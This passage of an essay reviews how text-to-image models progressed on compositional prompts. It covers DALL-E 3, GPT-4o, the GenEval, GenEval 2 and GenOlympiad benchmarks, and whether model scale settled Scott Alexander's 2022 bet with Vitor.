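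More ratings might have settled whether the llama picture was correct, but they would probably not have confirmed the claim, because Alexander also needed the farmer picture to count. None of the ten raters accepted that picture, and with that result the confidence interval for the share of all such raters who would accept it reaches only 31%, well short of a majority.

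## What later models could do, and how the bet ended

The bettors had set the test for 1 June 2025. By July, Alexander had announced for a second time that he had won, in a post called *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. He appears to have won using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model available through ChatGPT, but this is unconfirmed. The results on the individual prompts are also unconfirmed, as is whether Vitor formally conceded.

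GPT-4o would have avoided two of the problems with the Imagen claim. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced the image generator on 25 March, nearly ten weeks before the test date, for both free and paying users. Readers could therefore run the five prompts themselves, which nobody outside Google could do with Imagen. Alexander also wouldn't have needed to replace the people in his prompts with robots. The rules in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) allowed pictures of people, and even of photorealistic children as long as the user wasn't editing a photograph of a child.

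A win would also fit the rough estimate from ConceptMix that GPT-Image-1 would win a bet like Alexander's about 84% of the time. GPT-Image-1 is the version of this generator that OpenAI sells to developers.

### What DALL-E 3 fixed

Alexander had originally expected DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, to solve the problem. Fu and colleagues used it to make ten pictures for each of Conwell and Ullman's prompts, some of them reworded. For "in", "on" and "near", the share of people who accepted a picture rose from under 40% on average to over 80%. Unlike DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 did about equally well with agents and with physical arrangements.

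GPT-4 sometimes rewrites a user's prompt before passing it to DALL-E 3. Fu and colleagues repeated each request until DALL-E 3 used their exact words, so the improvement didn't come from GPT-4 rewording the prompts.

They then took 30 prompts and swapped the two nouns in each, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". They used DALL-E 3's "vivid" style, which suited the reversed prompts better than "natural". Even so, agreement was significantly lower for the reversed prompts. It dropped most for "chasing", "on" and "in". It hardly changed for "near" and "touching", where the swap doesn't affect the meaning. It also hardly changed for "helping", even though the swap does change the meaning there.

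The researchers think DALL-E 3 struggled with the reversed prompts because such scenes are rare in its training data. They couldn't inspect that data, so they had GPT-3 estimate how probable each sentence was and compared the estimates with people's ratings of the pictures. The correlation was statistically significant but very weak, at 0.09. This adds little support for the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and vocabulary. The large drop in performance for a rabbit chasing a tiger is better evidence.

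A third experiment is closer to the bet because its prompts stack relations, as Alexander's do, especially the raven prompt. Fu and colleagues wrote 60 prompts with three things and two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". A few combinations did well, including two uses of "in", but for most combinations people rejected most of the pictures. DALL-E 3 might still have got one such picture in ten right, but it had clearly not mastered this kind of prompt.

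### From DALL-E 2 to GPT-4o on one test

GenEval, a test by Ghosh and colleagues, compares models by giving them the same 553 prompts, divided into six groups. The prompts ask for one object, two objects, two to four objects of one kind, an object of a given colour, two objects in a given position, or two objects of different colours. A program finds the objects in each picture and checks their number and position. It then replaces the background with grey, and CLIP identifies the colours. The overall score is the average of the six group scores.

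In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the test on GPT-4o within days of its release. OpenAI had not yet released an API for the generator, so they wrote scripts that entered each prompt on its website in a new window.

| Task | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Counting | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Colour of one object | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
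| Position | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Attribute binding | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The largest gains were in position and attribute binding, the two skills at the centre of the dispute. DALL-E 2 could nearly always draw a single object, but it put two objects in the right places only one time in ten. Counting did not improve between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3.

These scores are per-image success rates, so GenEval's scoring is stricter than the bet's, which required only one correct picture out of ten. But GenEval's prompts are much simpler, and none of them combines a position with a colour.

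The figures for GPT-4o are probably too low. Kamath and colleagues found that the scores from GenEval's program were within about three percentage points of people's for models released before the test, but about 11 points too low on average for the four newest models they checked. They didn't check GPT-4o, but if its figures are also too low, the improvement since DALL-E 2 was larger than the table shows.

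The GenEval 2 test uses human judges and prompts that combine unusual things, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". The prompts have six and a half conditions on average, about as many as Alexander's.

| Model | Year | Conditions met | Prompts entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 33.7% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 67.8% | 14.3% |
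| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 82.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 84.4% | 31.0% |

Successive models got steadily better at the same prompts, which is good evidence for the trend Alexander was betting on. If all prompts were equally hard, a model that is right 2.5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of winning under the bet's rules, and one that is right 31% of the time would almost certainly win. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the second model's chances would be lower, but probably still good.

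The newest models were still far from reliable. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right positions only 60% of the time. Even the best models almost never got everything right on the prompts with the most conditions.

### Harder prompts in 2026

By 2026 GenEval had become too easy to separate the best models. The top score had risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90, so Mun and colleagues were already treating the test as secondary. *GenOlympiad*, from October 2026, replaces it with 801 prompts that researchers wrote with AI help to be as hard as possible. Examples include a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun, and 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131.

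Each prompt comes with easy and hard questions. A picture that fails any easy question, such as whether there are many dice, scores zero. The strict score is the percentage of prompts for which a picture passes every question, while the relaxed score gives partial credit. A language model marks the relevant parts of the picture, such as by drawing a box around each die, and an ordinary program counts and adds. The results agreed with the majority of three people on 95.3% of a sample of questions.

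| System | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (2025) | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 (2026) | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (2026) | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro (2025) | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 56.1 |

Google's Nano Banana Pro did best among the text-to-image models working from the original prompts. The researchers left out pictures in which the language model could not mark the evidence. Weaker models produced more of these, so their results may look slightly better than they should.

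Nano Banana Pro's strict score of 23.9 does not mean that it would have trouble with the bet. Alexander's prompts state everything the picture must contain, and the hard part is attaching each detail to the right subject. The model doesn't have to add up dice or work out where a needle should point. *GenOlympiad* also includes only prompts that are hard for the best models, and it warns that the scores don't represent performance on easy ones. GPT-Image-1 scores 5.2 on *GenOlympiad*, yet the ConceptMix results suggest it could probably win the bet.

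Marcus's more recent objections also concern knowledge more than the arrangement of a scene. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, he looked at a newer ChatGPT model's attempt to label the parts of a bicycle, a test he had used before. It impressed him at first, but he found several errors, including a rear brake labelled as the seat stay, which is part of the frame. This is a fair criticism of the diagram, but a model that confuses those parts could still follow a prompt about which figure should wear a hat.

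In the last row of the table, GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can write software, wrote a program that drew the picture. A program can place exactly 23 dice because its author can state the number in the code. WordsEye, the 2001 system that arranged ready-made objects by rule, had the same advantage. In the older argument about compositionality, Marcus could point out that explicit rules beat image generation, and Alexander could answer that a neural network wrote them. The coded pictures were less attractive than those of the best image generators.

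OpenAI has released another generator since then. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), from November, emphasises speed and more precise editing.

### Whether size was the cause

In June 2022, Alexander expected a much larger model of basically the same kind to fix DALL-E 2's errors. A win in 2025 would confirm that the errors went away, but not that size alone fixed them, because OpenAI had changed much more than the size of its models.

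OpenAI improved the captions in DALL-E 3's training data, as *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) notes. A caption that says which object is red gives a model a better chance to learn attribute binding than one that just names the objects. OpenAI also added GPT-4 to rewrite users' prompts.

GPT-4o was a bigger departure. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are diffusion models, while OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive and built into the language model. OpenAI trained the system on images and text together, then applied what it calls "aggressive post-training". It does not give the number of parameters and gives few other details. Autoregressive image generation was not new, and heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* compares the approach with Parti's.

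Yan and colleagues tried to infer the rest from the pictures. They trained a classifier to distinguish images made by diffusion models from those made by autoregressive models, and it consistently labelled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion. They suggest that an autoregressive model generates a plan for the picture and a diffusion model turns the plan into pixels, which would fit OpenAI's description. But this is an inference from traces in the finished images, and their table lists the architecture as "Unknown". Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the improvement came from the model's size.

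Experiments on open models can separate the causes better. In *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), researchers trained a model in three sizes on ImageNet alone. The GenEval scores, from smallest to largest, were 0.61, 0.58 and 0.61. The larger models made slightly more attractive pictures but were no better at combining things. The researchers suspect that the smallest model had already learned nearly everything about composition that can be learned from ImageNet.

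*VSC* (2025) instead kept the models the same and added data. The researchers trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on between 5,000 and 90,000 artificial images. Both got steadily better at giving objects the right colours, textures and shapes as the number of images rose to 30,000, then improved only slightly.

These experiments are small compared with anything OpenAI or Google does, and a larger model may need far more varied data before its size helps. But they show that size isn't always what limits a model. Comparisons of larger systems have given mixed results. Ghosh and colleagues found that bigger models did better on only some GenEval tasks, and Wang and colleagues, who compared text encoders, found that larger ones helped some compositional skills much more than others.

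A language model can also improve the pictures by rewriting the prompts, with no change to the image model. When Kamath and colleagues had GPT-4o expand the GenEval 2 prompts into longer descriptions, the share that Flux, an open image model, got entirely right rose from 15.3% to 29.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gained only about one point. In *GenOlympiad*, rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score, while rewriting by a smaller specialised model made almost no difference. A more capable language model may therefore help even if the image generator stays the same size, and part of that capability may itself come from scale.

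Some of Yan and colleagues' comparisons more directly support scale as an explanation. Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose larger version has 7 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on GenEval's position task (0.79 to 0.75) and on attribute binding (0.66 to 0.61), so a fairly small model was enough for those tasks. But on WISE, which tests prompts that require knowledge, such as how an octopus behaves in danger, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro scored 0.35. Janus-Pro also combines language and images in one model, so that alone can't explain GPT-4o's lead on WISE, though greater size or better data might.

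### The case that scale will not be enough

Vatsa and colleagues make the sceptical case in a survey of research on counting, spatial relations and negation (prompts that say what to leave out). They argue that larger models improve a little at each skill separately but still fail when a prompt combines them. To measure this, they compare F, the chance that a picture meets every requirement, with the chance expected if success at one had no effect on the others:

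ρ = F / (F_count · F_spatial · F_negation).

If ρ is 1, the skills don't interfere. In their example, a model succeeds at each of the three skills 70% of the time, so it should succeed at all three together about 34% of the time. A ρ of 0.58 would reduce that to 20%. If interference on this scale persisted as models grew, they would remain much worse at complicated scenes than you would expect from their success rates on each skill alone.

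The GenEval 2 results don't show much interference of this kind. At its best, Qwen-Image got 35.8% of prompts entirely right, about 0.94 times the rate expected if its success on each condition were independent of the others. This is a crude check, since some conditions are harder than others and GenEval 2 does not test negation. But it suggests that improving the separate skills should improve the combinations too, whether the improvement comes from model size or something else.

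The survey makes a stronger point about training data. Only about 0.4% to 2.5% of captions in several widely used collections contain an explicit negation, and prompts that combine negation, counting and position are much rarer. A larger model trained on the same captions would have little more to learn from. But none of Alexander's prompts contains a negation or a number, so a model could meet the bet's terms and still be poor at both.

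### Why the forecast did not depend on the cause

Alexander can reasonably reply that he bet on what the best image model could do by a certain date, and that the terms didn't require it to be a larger DALL-E 2. His main evidence in 2022 was that new models had succeeded where older ones failed. That pattern could continue even if he was wrong about its cause, just as medieval sailors could use tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides.

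The reply supports Alexander's forecast better than it supports the claim in the title of his June post, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. Someone who thought that better captions would fix the errors, or that image generators needed to be part of a language model, could also have expected a win by 2025, so the result doesn't show which explanation was right. His September 2022 claim, that scale and normal progress were enough to produce gains, is easier to defend because it covers nearly everything OpenAI changed.

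The cause still matters for predicting future progress. If the gains came mostly from size, developers can expect more from larger models. If they came mostly from captions and language models, progress depends on finding more improvements of that sort and may be less regular.

Success in 2025 would count against Vitor's theory more than against his decision to bet. He had said that truly solving the problem would take general, human-level intelligence, and he can point to the low scores on GenEval 2 and *GenOlympiad* to say that nobody has truly solved it. He could also argue that GPT-4o succeeded because it had acquired the internal world model that DALL-E 2 lacked, since OpenAI says the generator draws on all of GPT-4o's knowledge. But then ordinary training on text and images would have produced that world model within three years, which is much closer to what Alexander expected than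 to what Vitor expected.
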